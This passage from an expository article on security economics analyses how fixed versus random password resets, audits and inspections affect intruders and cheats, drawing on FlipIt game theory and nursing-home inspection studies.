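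Let X be the interval between one reset and the next. A thief who gets in at a random moment is more likely to land in a long interval than in a short one, in proportion to their lengths, and on average he arrives halfway through. His mean window is therefore

E[X²] / (2E[X])

If a firm's intervals are equally often 30 and 150 days long, the long ones take up five-sixths of the time. The thief therefore has a five-in-six chance of landing in a long interval, which gives him 75 days on average, and a one-in-six chance of landing in a short one, which gives him 15. His mean window is 65 days, well over half the average interval of 90.

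If every interval is exactly 90 days, the mean window is 45 days. With Poisson resets, E[X²] is 2 × 90², so the mean window is 90 days. The formula also equals (E[X]/2)(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the interval divided by its mean. Since c² is never negative, no schedule with the same number of resets has a shorter mean window than the fixed one.

Random resets therefore cost the firm more than fixed ones. If the thief earns a dollar a day by reading mail and can neither time his entry nor do anything else with the account, the firm loses on average 45 dollars per break-in with fixed dates and 90 with Poisson resets. The firm would need twice as many random resets to cut the loss to 45 dollars. The fixed schedule also ends every window within 90 days, whereas a Poisson window can last much longer.

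### Grabbing just before a known date

Fixed dates look worse if the thief can also make a quick grab. Under Poisson resets, he had to choose between reading for v = 1 dollar a day and sending a false invoice worth M = 60 dollars, and reading was the better choice when the mean was 90 days. If he knows the reset date, he can do both by reading until the last day and sending the invoice just before the password changes.

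A thief who gets in at a random moment might learn the date of the next reset from a reminder in the account's mail. He then earns an average of 45 dollars from reading and 60 from the invoice, for a total of 105. If he can choose when to steal the password, he can trick the employee into revealing it the day after a change, which gives him the full 90 days and earns him 150 dollars. Under Poisson resets, choosing the day doesn't help him, and he still expects 90 dollars. Work on *FlipIt* favours random resets against attackers who watch the defender's moves for the same reason.

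What if the thief knows the 90-day rule but not the date? One more day of reading earns him v, but he risks losing the grab if the reset comes that day. He should therefore keep reading as long as

λ(t) < v / M

The thief keeps reading while the hazard rate is below 1/60 per day. With fixed dates, the hazard rate after t days inside is 1/(90 − t), which reaches 1/60 on day 30. He therefore reads for 30 days, grabs if he still has access, and earns 65 dollars on average. If the firm loses only what he gains, it is still better off against this thief with fixed dates than with Poisson resets. But if a grab costs the firm 200 dollars, its average loss is 158 dollars with fixed dates, compared with 90 under Poisson resets, because two in three such thieves keep access long enough to grab.

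The same rule applies to schedules that are only partly random. Every schedule in the table has a mean interval of 90 days. Where an interval is given as a range, all values within it are equally likely. The last two columns are for a thief who knows the schedule and enters just after a reset.

| Interval between resets | Mean window after a random entry | Thief's average gain | Firm's loss if a grab costs it 200 dollars |
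|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 90 days | 45 days | 150 | 290 |
| 60 to 120 days | 47 days | 120 | 260 |
| 0 to 180 days | 60 days | 100 | 147 |
| Poisson | 90 days | 90 | 90 |

Moving each reset by up to a month in either direction adds less than two days to the mean window and reduces the best-informed thief's take by 30 dollars. He still makes the grab. He knows he is safe for 60 days, so he reads for that long and then sends the invoice. With Poisson resets, the hazard rate stays at 1/90 per day, so he never has a reason to grab.

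### Audits that find old thefts

If auditors can't detect past thefts, an announced audit deters theft only while it lasts. The bookkeeper from the earlier example would steal until the day before, stop during the audit and start again afterwards.

Known dates do much less harm if auditors find every theft since their last visit. With the bookkeeper's earlier incomes and discount rate of 5 per cent, one random audit every ten years on average was just enough to keep her honest. With an audit every τ years on a known date, she is most tempted right after an audit, when she could steal for the whole interval before losing her job. She stays honest if

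e^(−rτ) ≥ (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

where U₁ is the value of the honest job, 1 million dollars, and U₀ is the value of stealing forever without being caught, 3 million. The firm must therefore audit at least every 8.1 years.

That is more often than once in ten years, but it costs the firm no more in present value, because some random audits come early and must be paid for sooner. If the firm also discounts at 5 per cent, its future audits cost as much in total as two audits today under either schedule.

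The tie depends on the job lasting equally long whether or not she steals. Let d again be the extra hazard from stealing, which may, for example, bankrupt the branch. Let b be the rate at which honest work finishes the job, as when a researcher makes the discovery a grant was meant to fund. An honest employee's effective discount rate is then r + b and a thief's is r + d. The next table keeps the same incomes and sets b or d at 5 per cent a year.

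| Effect of conduct on the job | Longest fixed interval | Cost of fixed audits | Mean random interval | Cost of random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 years | 2.00 | 10 years | 2.00 |
| Stealing may end it (d = 0.05) | 11.0 years | 1.37 | 20 years | 1.00 |
| Honest work may finish it (b = 0.05) | 3.6 years | 2.27 | 4 years | 2.50 |

Random dates require fewer audits, in present value, when the goal is to prevent a breakdown, and fixed dates require fewer when the goal is to achieve a breakthrough.

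The difference comes from effective impatience, which is how quickly each side discounts the future given that the job may end. As an event moves further into the future, its discounted weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Spreading the audit around its average date therefore raises its average weight, because the early dates add more than the late ones take away. This raises both the firm's audit costs and the threat to the employee. If stealing may end the job, a thief discounts faster than the firm, so the threat grows by more than the cost. If honest work may finish the job, the firm expects to stop paying for audits at that point. It therefore discounts its audit costs faster than a thief discounts her dismissal, and the cost grows by more than the threat.

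In the breakdown case, the firm would ideally spread the audit dates as widely as possible, auditing either almost immediately or in the distant future. But an employee who got through the early period would know she was safe and start stealing. A constant hazard rate avoids this because she faces the same risk whichever day she starts.

Auditors may also miss thefts that have left no evidence yet. An employee who has just passed one audit would then probably pass another the next week, so the firm should space its audits out. This favours fixed dates unless stealing is likely enough to end the job. Even then, the firm should wait a while after each audit before it starts to randomise. In the example with d = 0.05, suppose a theft leaves evidence after a year on average. The cheapest schedule then has no audits for about three years, a 14 per cent chance of one at that point, and random audits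 about once every 17 years after that. If the employee can quickly remove the evidence before a known date, random audits are better again.

### When only recent effort shows

Inspectors often cannot tell what happened before they arrived. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator whose inspections reveal only a firm's current quality, which is either high or low. Shocks arrive at rate φ, and the harder the firm is working when one arrives, the more likely its quality is to be high afterwards. The firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's belief about its quality, and each inspection makes the true quality public.

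Today's effort pays off only if its effect on quality lasts until the next inspection. The firm therefore discounts a future inspection at r + φ. If T is the wait for that inspection and k is the cost of effort, full effort pays if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r + φ)T)] ≥ k(r + φ)/φ

Let q be the right-hand side of the condition. With fixed dates, the condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection. As the next one approaches, the firm has more incentive than it needs, so the regulator is spending more on inspections than necessary. Random inspections at a constant rate of (r + φ)q/(1 − q) give the firm just enough incentive at all times. Varas and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest schedule if the regulator cares only about effort.

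Suppose r is 5 per cent, shocks come every two years on average and q is one half. The regulator can inspect every 15 months on known dates or at random every 22 months on average. In present value, the fixed inspections cost as much as 15.4 inspections today and the random ones as much as 11.

As with the bookkeeper, the answer depends on who discounts faster. Random dates are cheaper here because the regulator discounts its costs at r, while the firm discounts the inspection at the faster rate r + φ. Varas and colleagues point out that fixed dates would be cheaper if the regulator discounted its costs faster than r + φ. The firm discounts faster because its old neglect fades from view, even if its conduct has no effect on how long the relationship lasts. The bookkeeper's old thefts stay in the books, so fixed and random dates were tied in her case until her conduct affected how long the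 job lasted.

A regulator may also want information for its own sake, for example to help parents choose a school. It has little to learn immediately after an inspection, so if information is its only aim, it should inspect at regular intervals. If it also cares about effort, it may do best to combine fixed and random dates. It leaves a firm alone for a fixed time after each inspection, then either inspects it, with some probability, or adds it to a pool of firms that it inspects at random. The cheaper inspections are, the more often the regulator will inspect just to learn. These regular visits may give firms enough incentive by themselves, but random dates become more useful as effort becomes more burdensome for firms.

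### Inspectors who cannot commit

So far we have assumed that the defender keeps to its announced schedule. But if audits cost money and the bookkeeper is honest, the firm saves money by skipping one. If audits are random and happen once every ten years on average, she has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none for ten years even when the firm keeps its promise, so a gap that long doesn't tell her whether the audits have stopped. If the dates are fixed, she notices the first missed audit.

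*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an inspector who cannot commit to a schedule. She can fine a firm up to a limit, and the firm can report its own breaches. In the inspector's best equilibrium, she inspects at fixed intervals while the firm reports that it is complying. When the firm reports a breach, she stops inspecting and fines it until it complies again. The firm pays less if it reports a breach early, so it has no reason to stay silent and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection. It makes its full effort throughout and reports truthfully.

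Random dates don't help this inspector. She will choose between an early and a late inspection at random only if both are worth the same to her. Since waiting postpones the cost of inspecting, the relationship must become less favourable to her after a late inspection, or she would always wait. But if the two dates are worth the same, she loses nothing by always choosing the earlier one, and Wagner and Knoepfle show that she can do this without weakening the firm's incentives.

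Wagner and Knoepfle also find that random dates would lower the regulator's costs if it could commit to them. Their result differs from Varas and colleagues' because the two papers make different assumptions about commitment. Each paper offers a reason why American rules require aircraft inspections at regular intervals. Varas and colleagues point to the value of finding hazards, while Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that the regulator may also need to show that it is still watching.

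A regulator of many firms can make a promise of random inspections believable by committing to inspect a set fraction of them in each period. Another option, suggested by Wagner and Knoepfle, is for one body to plan the inspections and another to carry them out, with records that the public can check. For password resets, software can draw the dates, so no one can put off deciding when to reset.

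### Nursing homes in the United States

Evidence on the timing of inspections is scarce because regulators usually see how a firm behaves only when they inspect it. Varas and colleagues cite a field experiment in which companies subject to random safety inspections had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries than companies without inspections. That comparison shows that inspections help, but not how much of the effect is due to the random dates.

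Nursing homes are an exception, because they must report daily staff hours from their payrolls. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, used these reports to study what homes do between inspections. State agencies must inspect each home without warning at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. 74 per cent of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The weekly chance of an inspection is close to zero at first and starts to rise sharply after about 35 weeks. Like the thief whose reset comes after 60 to 120 days, a home knows it is safe for months, even though it can't predict the date of the next inspection.

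The researchers combined staffing measures from 2017 to 2019 with the use of physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs into a single index of effort. They compared each home with itself at different times since its last inspection, adjusting for changes that affected all homes in the same calendar week. They also used patient records from 2013 to 2019 to measure the share of patients who survived the next four weeks.

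Effort jumped in the week of the inspection. It stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors could still return to check that the home had corrected its faults, and then settled at a low level. It rose again modestly as the next inspection became likely, by roughly 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations of a home's own effort in the middle of the cycle.

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, also find that homes respond strongly to an inspection and that nearly all of the responses disappear as soon as it ends. The inspection ratings still predict which homes are better, but they are unlikely to show how good any home normally is.

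Patient survival followed the same pattern as effort. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation of extra effort goes with 5.4 per cent lower mortality, and a tenth of that with about 0.5 per cent fewer deaths. Short-stay patients, who are mostly recovering from a hospital stay, account for nearly all of the change. For-profit homes adjusted their effort more than non-profit ones.

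The pattern could arise without any slacking if homes admitted sicker patients at certain times. To check this, the researchers predicted each patient's survival from information that predates the stay. The average prediction for patients in a home changed by no more than 0.02 per cent over the inspection cycle. The results were similar when the researchers followed patients for up to a year, so the extra effort did not just delay deaths by a few weeks. Homes also raised their effort sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, as expected if they were responding to the risk of inspection.

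The estimated effect of effort on survival is less certain than the pattern. The estimate attributes the whole change in survival to whatever moves with the index, but managers may also supervise staff more closely before an inspection, and payroll data would not show that directly.

### Simulated schedules

Gandhi and colleagues then built a model in which each home weighs the burden of effort against a better result if inspectors come soon. They fitted it to the observed cycle and simulated other schedules. In the fitted model, 75 per cent of the effort that counts towards the result comes from the week of the inspection, 19 per cent from the week before and 6 per cent from all earlier weeks. Inspectors therefore see almost none of the slack from earlier in the year. This is much closer to the fading quality in the model by Varas and colleagues than to auditors who find every old theft.

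The table compares three schedules with the same number of inspections. Information is the share of the regulator's possible uncertainty about a home's quality that inspections remove, averaged over all weeks.

| Schedule | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Same week in every cycle | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same risk in every week | 978 | 54.8% |

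Random dates would save 92 more lives a year than the current schedule, and fully predictable dates would save about 115 fewer. Homes respond more to the first few percentage points of weekly inspection risk than to later ones, so the same total risk produces more effort when spread evenly. The gain from random dates is about the same as from 10 per cent more inspections. In the 2025 version of the study, Gandhi and colleagues estimated the equivalent increase in inspections at 12 per cent.

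The information loss is small because a home's quality changes quickly. By the middle of a typical cycle, regulators know little about a home's current quality beyond its long-run average under any schedule. Gandhi and colleagues calculate that a regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to be indifferent between the current schedule and the random one.

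No home in the data faced the same risk every week, so the simulation has to predict how homes would behave under a schedule they have never experienced. The researchers' range of 88 to 96 for the 92 extra lives looks too narrow. The standard error of the link between effort and survival alone is about 15 per cent of the estimate, which would make the range several times wider. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because it follows from homes responding less and less to additional risk.

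Random dates would also make extra inspections more useful. According to the simulation, 25 per cent more inspections would save another 226 lives a year on the current schedule and another 247 on a random one. But state health departments reportedly struggle to carry out even the inspections now required, whereas changing the dates would require few extra resources.

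## How often the defender should reset

Resetting passwords more often limits a thief's access, but the firm pays for every reset. A thief who loses access must decide whether another password is worth its price. If resets are frequent enough, the password isn't worth buying and the thief gives up. The firm must decide whether resetting that often costs less than tolerating the thief.

### A contest for hidden control

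FlipIt, a game by van Dijk and colleagues, models this contest. Either player can move at any time to take control of a resource, and keeps it until the other moves. Players can't see each other's moves and learn who held the resource only when they move themselves. They therefore waste many moves, as when a firm resets a password that nobody has stolen.

Each move costs the defender k₀ and the exploiter k₁, measured in days of control. If a thief earns 2 dollars a day from an account and pays 20 dollars for a stolen password, k₁ is 10 days. Each player's payoff is the long-run share of time in control, minus the average cost of moves per day. A firm with k₀ = 5 that resets every 50 days and holds its account 70 per cent of the time has a payoff of 0.7 − 5/50, or 0.6.

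The result depends on what the exploiter learns when he breaks in. An uninformed exploiter learns nothing useful, so he could schedule all his entries in advance. An informed exploiter learns exactly when the last reset happened each time he breaks in. Van Dijk and colleagues consider the informed case realistic for passwords, because a thief can try the old password from time to time and see when it stops working.

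### When another break-in no longer pays

Suppose that resets come at a constant hazard rate λ. Whenever the exploiter enters, the next reset is 1/λ days away on average. He therefore pays k₁ for at most 1/λ days of expected control, and he has nothing to gain if

λ ≥ 1/k₁

Under the drop-out condition with k₁ = 10 days, resets that come every 10 days on average are enough to keep the attacker out. Knowing the date of the last reset doesn't help the attacker, because Poisson resets are memoryless.

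Now suppose the firm resets exactly every δ days. An informed exploiter can work out all later reset dates from one break-in. He then enters just after each reset and gets the full δ days for k₁, so he quits only if δ is less than k₁. With any longer interval, he holds the account almost all the time, and the firm pays for resets that don't help it. An uninformed exploiter enters at a random point in the interval and gets δ/2 days on average, so he quits if δ is less than 2k₁.

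| Schedule | Mean interval that keeps out an uninformed exploiter | Mean interval that keeps out an informed exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | k₁ or less | k₁ or less |
| Fixed | Less than 2k₁ | Less than k₁ |

A firm that can hide its reset dates needs half as many resets on a fixed schedule as on a Poisson one. If it can't hide them, it needs the same number on either schedule to keep the exploiter out.

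The two schedules still differ if the firm resets less often than this. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that even an informed exploiter can do no better against Poisson resets than to break in at equal intervals of s days, where

e^(−λs)(1 + λs) = 1 − λk₁

The chance that the attacker still has access s days after his last break-in is e^(−λs). He should break in again when this chance has fallen to his plan's average daily payoff. With k₁ = 10 and a reset every 20 days on average, he breaks in every 34 days and holds the account 48 per cent of the time. If the resets came exactly every 20 days, he would hold it all the time.

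The drop-out condition applies only to gains that build up over time. A one-time gain, such as the money from the false invoice, is the same however often the defender resets, so the condition does not cover it.

### Why the firm gains by announcing its rate

Suppose that both sides move at fixed intervals, neither knows the other's dates, a reset costs the firm k₀ = 1 day, and a break-in costs the exploiter k₁ = 1.5 days. In the equilibrium that van Dijk and colleagues derive, the firm resets every 3 days and the exploiter breaks in every 4.5 days. The exploiter holds the account a third of the time, but his break-ins cost him just as much, so his payoff is zero. The firm holds the account two-thirds of the time and its resets cost it a third, so its payoff is one-third.

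If the firm instead publicly commits to resetting slightly more often than every 3 days, the exploiter quits. The firm then has the account all the time and its payoff rises to almost two-thirds, although it resets practically as often as before. It can't get this result without the commitment, because if the exploiter stayed away, the firm would save money by stopping its resets, and he would then come back.

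Commitment matters even more when the two sides have equal costs. Both get a payoff of zero in the equilibrium, but a firm that announces its rate first can get one-half. The same analysis finds that if k₁ is at least 0.54 times k₀, the firm's best plan is to drive out an exploiter who knows the rate but not the dates. If break-ins cost less than that, the firm should reset less often and accept that the exploiter will hold the account most of the time.

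### The price of an email password

In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues estimated each side's costs in a contest for a company email account. They took the cost of a reset, 17 dollars, from a 2004 case study of help-desk calls at a beverage company. A 2008 report on underground markets gave prices of 4 to 30 dollars for a stolen email password. They assumed that control of the account was worth about 2 dollars a day to either side, so the defender's cost, k₀, is 8.5 days of control and the attacker's cost, k₁, is between 2 and 15 days.

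They then calculated the best Poisson reset rate for a firm whose rate the thief knows. The payoffs below are in dollars per day.

| Price of a password | k₁ | Firm's best mean interval | Thief breaks in every | Firm's payoff | Thief's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 2 days | 289 days | 35 days | 0.06 | 1.77 |
| $10 | 5 days | 116 days | 38 days | 0.14 | 1.46 |
| $18 | 9 days | 66 days | 42 days | 0.27 | 1.05 |
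| $20 | 10 days | 10 days | Never | 0.30 | 0 |
| $30 | 15 days | 15 days | Never | 0.87 | 0 |

The table lists 66 days, although the formula behind it gives about 62. When the price of a password rises from 18 to 20 dollars, the firm's best mean interval drops to 10 days, but its payoff rises by only 3 cents a day.

The next table shows why. It applies the same formulas with k₁ fixed at 10 days and different reset rates, and expresses everything as a percentage of the account's value.

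| Mean interval | Thief breaks in every | Firm's share of control | Cost of resets | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 51 days | 23.7 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| 55 days | 43 days | 30.4 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| 20 days | 34 days | 51.5 | 42.5 | 9.0 |
| 11 days | 44 days | 75.5 | 77.3 | −1.8 |
| 10 days | Never | 100.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 |

The firm can reset rarely, at little cost, and tolerate the thief, or it can reset just often enough to make him quit. Intervals between these two do worse. Resetting every 11 days, for example, costs nearly as much as deterrence but doesn't make the thief quit. When k₁ is 9, rare resets are clearly better, with a payoff of 13.4 per cent compared with 5.6 per cent for deterrence. When k₁ reaches 10, deterrence is ahead by a tenth of a percentage point, so the best interval becomes much shorter even though the two plans are worth almost the same to the firm. The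 change costs the thief 92 cents a day.

Deterrence is also the riskier plan. Suppose the firm resets every 10 days on average because it believes a password costs the thief 20 dollars, but he can get one for 16. He keeps breaking in, and the firm loses 33 cents a day after paying for its resets. If it had reset every 55 days instead, it would still be 23 cents a day ahead. A firm that knows the thief's costs only roughly has good reason to prefer the slower schedule when the two plans look equally good.

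Bowers and colleagues stress that their figures are only illustrations, and the results are sensitive to them. A help-desk call is not the same as a scheduled password change. The assumption that the account is worth the same to both sides matters even more. If a thief could earn only 20 cents a day from the account, he would need 20 days instead of two to earn back the 4 dollars a password costs him. The firm could then keep him out by resetting the password every 20 days, and its payoff would be 1.15 dollars a day, compared with 6 cents in the first table.

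### A thief who notices the reset

Bowers and colleagues call the common rule of a fixed 90-day reset a poor strategy and recommend random dates instead. The fixed rule costs the firm 19 cents a day and gives it no control against a thief who learns the dates. In the example with k₁ = 10, random resets every 90 days on average would give the firm control 24 per cent of the time.

But that advantage depends on an odd feature of the game: the thief buys a new password every 51 days without first checking whether the old one still works. The firm has control only while he has not yet noticed a reset. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest adding a cheap "probe" for this reason. If checking costs nothing, resets only add to the thief's expenses, as they did when he could steal each new password immediately. His payoff is then 1 − λk₁, and random resets every 90 days give the firm no more control than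 fixed ones do.

The drop-out condition still holds after this change, since 1 − λk₁ reaches zero at the same reset rate as before, but the firm's choice becomes simpler. If k₁ is below 8.5 days, the firm should never reset on a schedule, because deterrence would cost more than the account is worth. If k₁ is above 8.5 days, it should reset every k₁ days on average. Real thieves fall somewhere between this case and the earlier one, because a failed log-in may raise an alarm and they can't check constantly.

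A refinement of the Poisson schedule has the same weakness. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues had the defender wait a fixed time after each reset before starting the random wait, which raised the defender's payoff by 15 to 140 per cent. With k₀ = 5 and k₁ = 6.25, for example, a fixed wait of four days raised it from 0.20 to 0.475 and still kept the exploiter out, although the mean interval between resets grew from 6.25 days to about 9.6. But an exploiter who noticed each reset at once would come back, because he could give up 6.25 days' gains for about 9.6 days of control.

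### Cheap resets and expensive break-ins

Deterrence is much cheaper when a reset costs little compared with what it protects. Bowers and colleagues also consider a firm with 10,000 cryptographic keys, each protecting an employee's documents. Replacing a key costs 1 dollar, and a stolen key costs the firm 200 dollars a year. An attacker must spend 10,000 dollars on each break-in and earns 4 dollars a year from each key.

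Even if the attacker steals every key, he earns 40,000 dollars a year, so he needs three months to recover his costs. The firm can keep him out by replacing all its keys every three months, which costs 4 dollars per key per year. If he doesn't know when the keys last changed, replacing them every six months is enough.

The defender can wait even longer between resets if the attack might be detected. Suppose each stolen key has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the attack, and exposure makes all the stolen keys worthless. An attacker who takes all 10,000 then has a 37 per cent chance of profiting. Replacing keys every 248 days is enough to deter him, and costs 1.47 dollars per key per year.

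Besides resetting more often, a defender can change the costs of attacking and resetting. Bowers and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among several servers, so that a thief must break into all of them, and running software on virtual machines that staff can restore in minutes. Raising k₁ from one to four times k₀ increases the payoff of a defender who uses Poisson resets from 0.13 to 0.75.

### Break-ins that take time

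A reset helps a firm even if the thief notices it immediately, because he needs time to get back in. *Mitigating Covert Compromises* (Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags, 2013) includes this delay in a similar game. The exploiter sees every reset, and each new attack takes a random amount of time. If the defender resets again before the attack succeeds, the exploiter has to start over and pay for another attack.

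He should attack immediately after a reset or not at all, since waiting only shortens his window. Let F(a) be the probability that an attack succeeds within a days. If resets come every δ days, an attack gives him

∫₀^δ F(a) da

days of control on average, and he quits if this is less than k₁. If attacks succeeded instantly, the integral would equal δ, and the condition would be the one for an informed exploiter in FlipIt. Delay allows the firm to reset less often. If an attack takes a month on average, with an exponential distribution, and costs a month's gains, resets every 1.84 months keep him out.

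Laszka and colleagues find that the firm's best reply to such an exploiter is always a fixed interval, which they note contradicts FlipIt's advice to randomise. An exploiter who sees every reset learns nothing more from a regular schedule. Random intervals also help him, because he gains more from the longer intervals than he loses from the shorter ones. He is probably still trying to get in just after a reset, so doubling an interval more than doubles his expected time in control.

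Their proof covers the firm's reply to a given pattern of attacks. They consider only fixed schedules when the firm can announce one, but the same argument about long and short intervals applies to random schedules. In the example, Poisson resets would have to come every 1.62 months on average to keep the exploiter out.

### Attackers who have no particular target

The firm in this model also faces untargeted attackers, such as criminals who take over any computer they can to send spam. These attackers have so many possible victims that one firm's reset schedule doesn't affect their plans, so resets can clean up after them but can't deter them.

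Suppose a clean computer stays clean for m days on average before such an attack succeeds, and the damage is then b dollars a day. A reset saves at most bm dollars on average, so the firm should not reset against these attackers alone if a reset costs more than that. More frequent attacks make m smaller and can therefore lead a firm to give up on resets, because a clean computer doesn't stay clean long enough to recover the cost.

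Announcing the schedule again makes a large difference to the targeted exploiter. In the main numerical example of Laszka and colleagues, a reset costs the firm as much as the targeted exploiter takes in one unit of time, and untargeted attackers do a tenth as much damage. Take the unit to be a month and the exploiter's monthly gain to be 1,000 dollars. Their formulas then give these results:

| Firm's plan | Interval | Targeted exploiter | Firm's monthly loss, including resets |
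|---|---|---|---|
| Never reset | None | Attacks once and stays | $1,100 |
| Equilibrium without an announcement | 4.0 months | Attacks after every reset | $1,080 |
| Announced schedule | 1.84 months | Stays away | $597 |

In equilibrium, resets are hardly worth making if the defender doesn't announce its schedule, but publicly committing to one cuts the firm's losses by almost half. Laszka and colleagues conclude that a defender should publish its schedule.

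The firm must again keep resetting as promised after the exploiter has gone, even though the untargeted attackers alone do too little damage to justify the resets. If a reset cost less than about 600 dollars in this example, the game without an announcement would have no equilibrium. The firm would reset fast enough to drive the exploiter away, slow down once he had gone, and have to speed up again when he came back.

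### Discounting the whole contest

FlipIt gives every day the same weight, however distant. Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues added a discount rate in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing* (2019), which also appeared as a journal article in 2021. For an exploiter with discount rate r who faces Poisson resets, the effective discount rate r + λ replaces λ in the drop-out condition, and he quits if

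r + λ ≥ 1/k₁

If r alone is at least 1/k₁, the attacker stays away even if the firm never resets. This can't happen in the original game, where one payment buys permanent control of an undefended account. Merlevede and colleagues regard this possibility as essential to a realistic model, because most attackers leave most systems alone.

Ordinary impatience rarely matters here. At 10 per cent a year, it would deter only an exploiter whose break-in cost at least ten years' gains. But r can also include the chance that the whole contest ends, for example because the firm replaces its email system. If this happens once a year on average and a break-in costs 300 days' gains, the firm needs a reset only every 4.6 years on average, compared with every 300 days if the system lasted for ever.

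The firm pays k₀ for a reset that removes the exploiter, who can then pay to return. When the contest ends, neither side gains or pays anything more. The firm can therefore pay to raise λ, but it can't use resets to change r.

The formulas for best replies show the difference. Suppose that both sides move at random, at constant rates, without seeing each other's moves. If the exploiter breaks in at rate a, Merlevede and colleagues show that his discounted share of control is a/(a + λ + r). His best rate is

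a = √((r + λ)/k₁) − (r + λ)

or zero if this is negative. Only the sum r + λ appears, so he responds to impatience exactly as he would to extra resets. His best rate first rises with that sum and then falls. With k₁ = 10 days and little impatience, he breaks in most often when resets come every 40 days on average. If resets are rarer, he seldom needs to return, and if they are more frequent, returning seldom pays.

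The firm's best reset rate is

λ = √(a/k₀) − a − r₀

where r₀ is its own discount rate, and again it should not reset if the result is negative. Impatience always makes the firm reset less. It pays for a reset today and gets the benefit later, and it already holds the account at the start, when control is worth most.

Discounting can also produce up to three equilibria, whereas the original game has one. In one example, the exploiter discounts at 0.5 per cent per period and the firm at 87 per cent, and a move costs the exploiter 0.75 and the firm 0.16. Each player's payoff is a share of the most that player could get.

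| Firm resets every | Exploiter breaks in every | Firm's payoff | Exploiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 13.0 periods | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 28.2 periods | 5.2 periods | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 4.3 periods | 3.1 periods | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Both players do best when the firm never resets. The impatient firm cares mainly about the early periods, when it still has control, while the patient exploiter cares about the long period afterward. They can still remain in the last equilibrium, because frequent break-ins give the firm a reason to reset often, which gives the exploiter a reason to keep returning. Such different discount rates are unusual, and Merlevede and colleagues note that most combinations of costs and discount rates produce only one equilibrium.

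In 2023, Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues extended the analysis to hyperbolic discounting in *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing*. The results depend on whether a player's weights on all future days add up to a finite total. If the total is infinite, the distant future outweighs any finite opening period, so the results of the original game hold unchanged and the defender's initial control makes no difference. They conclude that the original results carry over to the most common kind of human discounting. Sozou's curve for an unknown hazard rate also has an infinite total.

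### People playing against computers

Several experiments have tested how well people time their moves in games like FlipIt. Nochenson and Grossklags (2013) matched human participants with computerised opponents, and later experiments varied the on-screen feedback. Laszka and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that people struggle to identify the best choice when timing matters. Reitter and Grossklags (2019) report that familiarity with the task, willingness to take risks and a liking for effortful thinking had a positive effect on players' timing decisions.

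These experiments are only indirect evidence about the drop-out condition. A thief who misjudges his timing may keep buying passwords after they cost more than they earn him, and a firm that has paid to deter him would then still have an intruder. Because the opponents were computers, the experiments also do not show whether two people would settle into an equilibrium or whether an announced reset schedule would persuade a human exploiter to quit.

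## What forced password changes achieve

Universities, government agencies and many companies make people change their passwords every few months, even without signs of theft. The traditional reason is that a change limits how long a stolen password works. This helps only if nothing else would stop the thief sooner and the new password keeps the thief out.

### Which intruders a change can stop

Schneier's distinction between eavesdroppers, bank thieves and spies matters because random resets shorten long intrusions much more than short ones. Suppose an account's owner would take 180 days on average to notice someone secretly reading it. Random resets every 90 days on average would cut the eavesdropper's mean stay from 180 days to 60, because the hazard rates of detection and reset add. If a bank customer would notice missing money after two days on average, the same resets would cut the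 thief's mean stay only from 2 days to 1.96, and he would probably have taken the money already.

The spy has a different advantage, because he soon stops needing the password. Suppose he takes three days on average to install a back door, and his chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long he has been working. If resets come at random every 90 days on average, the chance that one comes before he finishes is 3/93, or about 3 per cent. Even if they averaged one a week, the reset would come first only 30 per cent of the time.

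Schneier advises people to change a company password occasionally. After a firm finds and removes a spy, it should make everyone change their passwords immediately.

Readers who commented on his essay thought he was too quick to dismiss regular changes of bank passwords. One pointed out that thieves may sell stolen passwords in bulk, which delays their use. If the delay is 30 days, random resets every 90 days on average make 28 per cent of the passwords worthless before the buyer tries them. Another reader noted that people use the same password on several sites, so changing the one at the bank protects that account if criminals later break into another site. Neither reader gave any data, but a blind reset can stop even a thief who would empty the account as soon as he got in, if it happens before he first uses the password.

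### When the intruder gets back in

So far, every reset has ended the intruder's access. Now suppose that after a share p of resets he can return immediately, for example because he guesses the new password. If each reset fails independently of the others, those that succeed still form a Poisson process, but the effective hazard rate falls from λ to

(1 − p)λ

The mean window grows from 1/λ to 1/[(1 − p)λ]. If p is 0.41 and resets come every 90 days on average, the mean window is about 153 days. The intruder's chance of keeping access for a year rises from less than 2 per cent to 9 per cent. To bring the mean back to 90 days, the firm would have to reset passwords every 53 days on average.

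If passwords must change every 90 days, an intruder who gets in at a random time has access for an average of 45 days before the first change. Each change that fails to lock him out gives him another 90 days. If each change fails with probability p, his access lasts 45 + 90p/(1 − p) days on average, or about 108 days if p is 0.41.

Failed resets also affect how the thief uses the account. In the earlier choice between quiet reading and a false invoice, he switched to the invoice if the mean reset time fell below 60 days. Resets every 45 days would make him switch if they all worked, but if he expects 41 per cent of them to fail, his mean time with access is 76 days and he goes on reading. At that failure rate, the firm must also reset the password about every six days to deter an exploiter whom resets every ten days would otherwise deter.

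### How often old passwords give away new ones

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) examines how often a password change shuts an intruder out. The study used 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which staff and students had used between 2004 and 2009 for services such as email and payroll. The university required a new password every three months and prohibited reusing an old one within a year.

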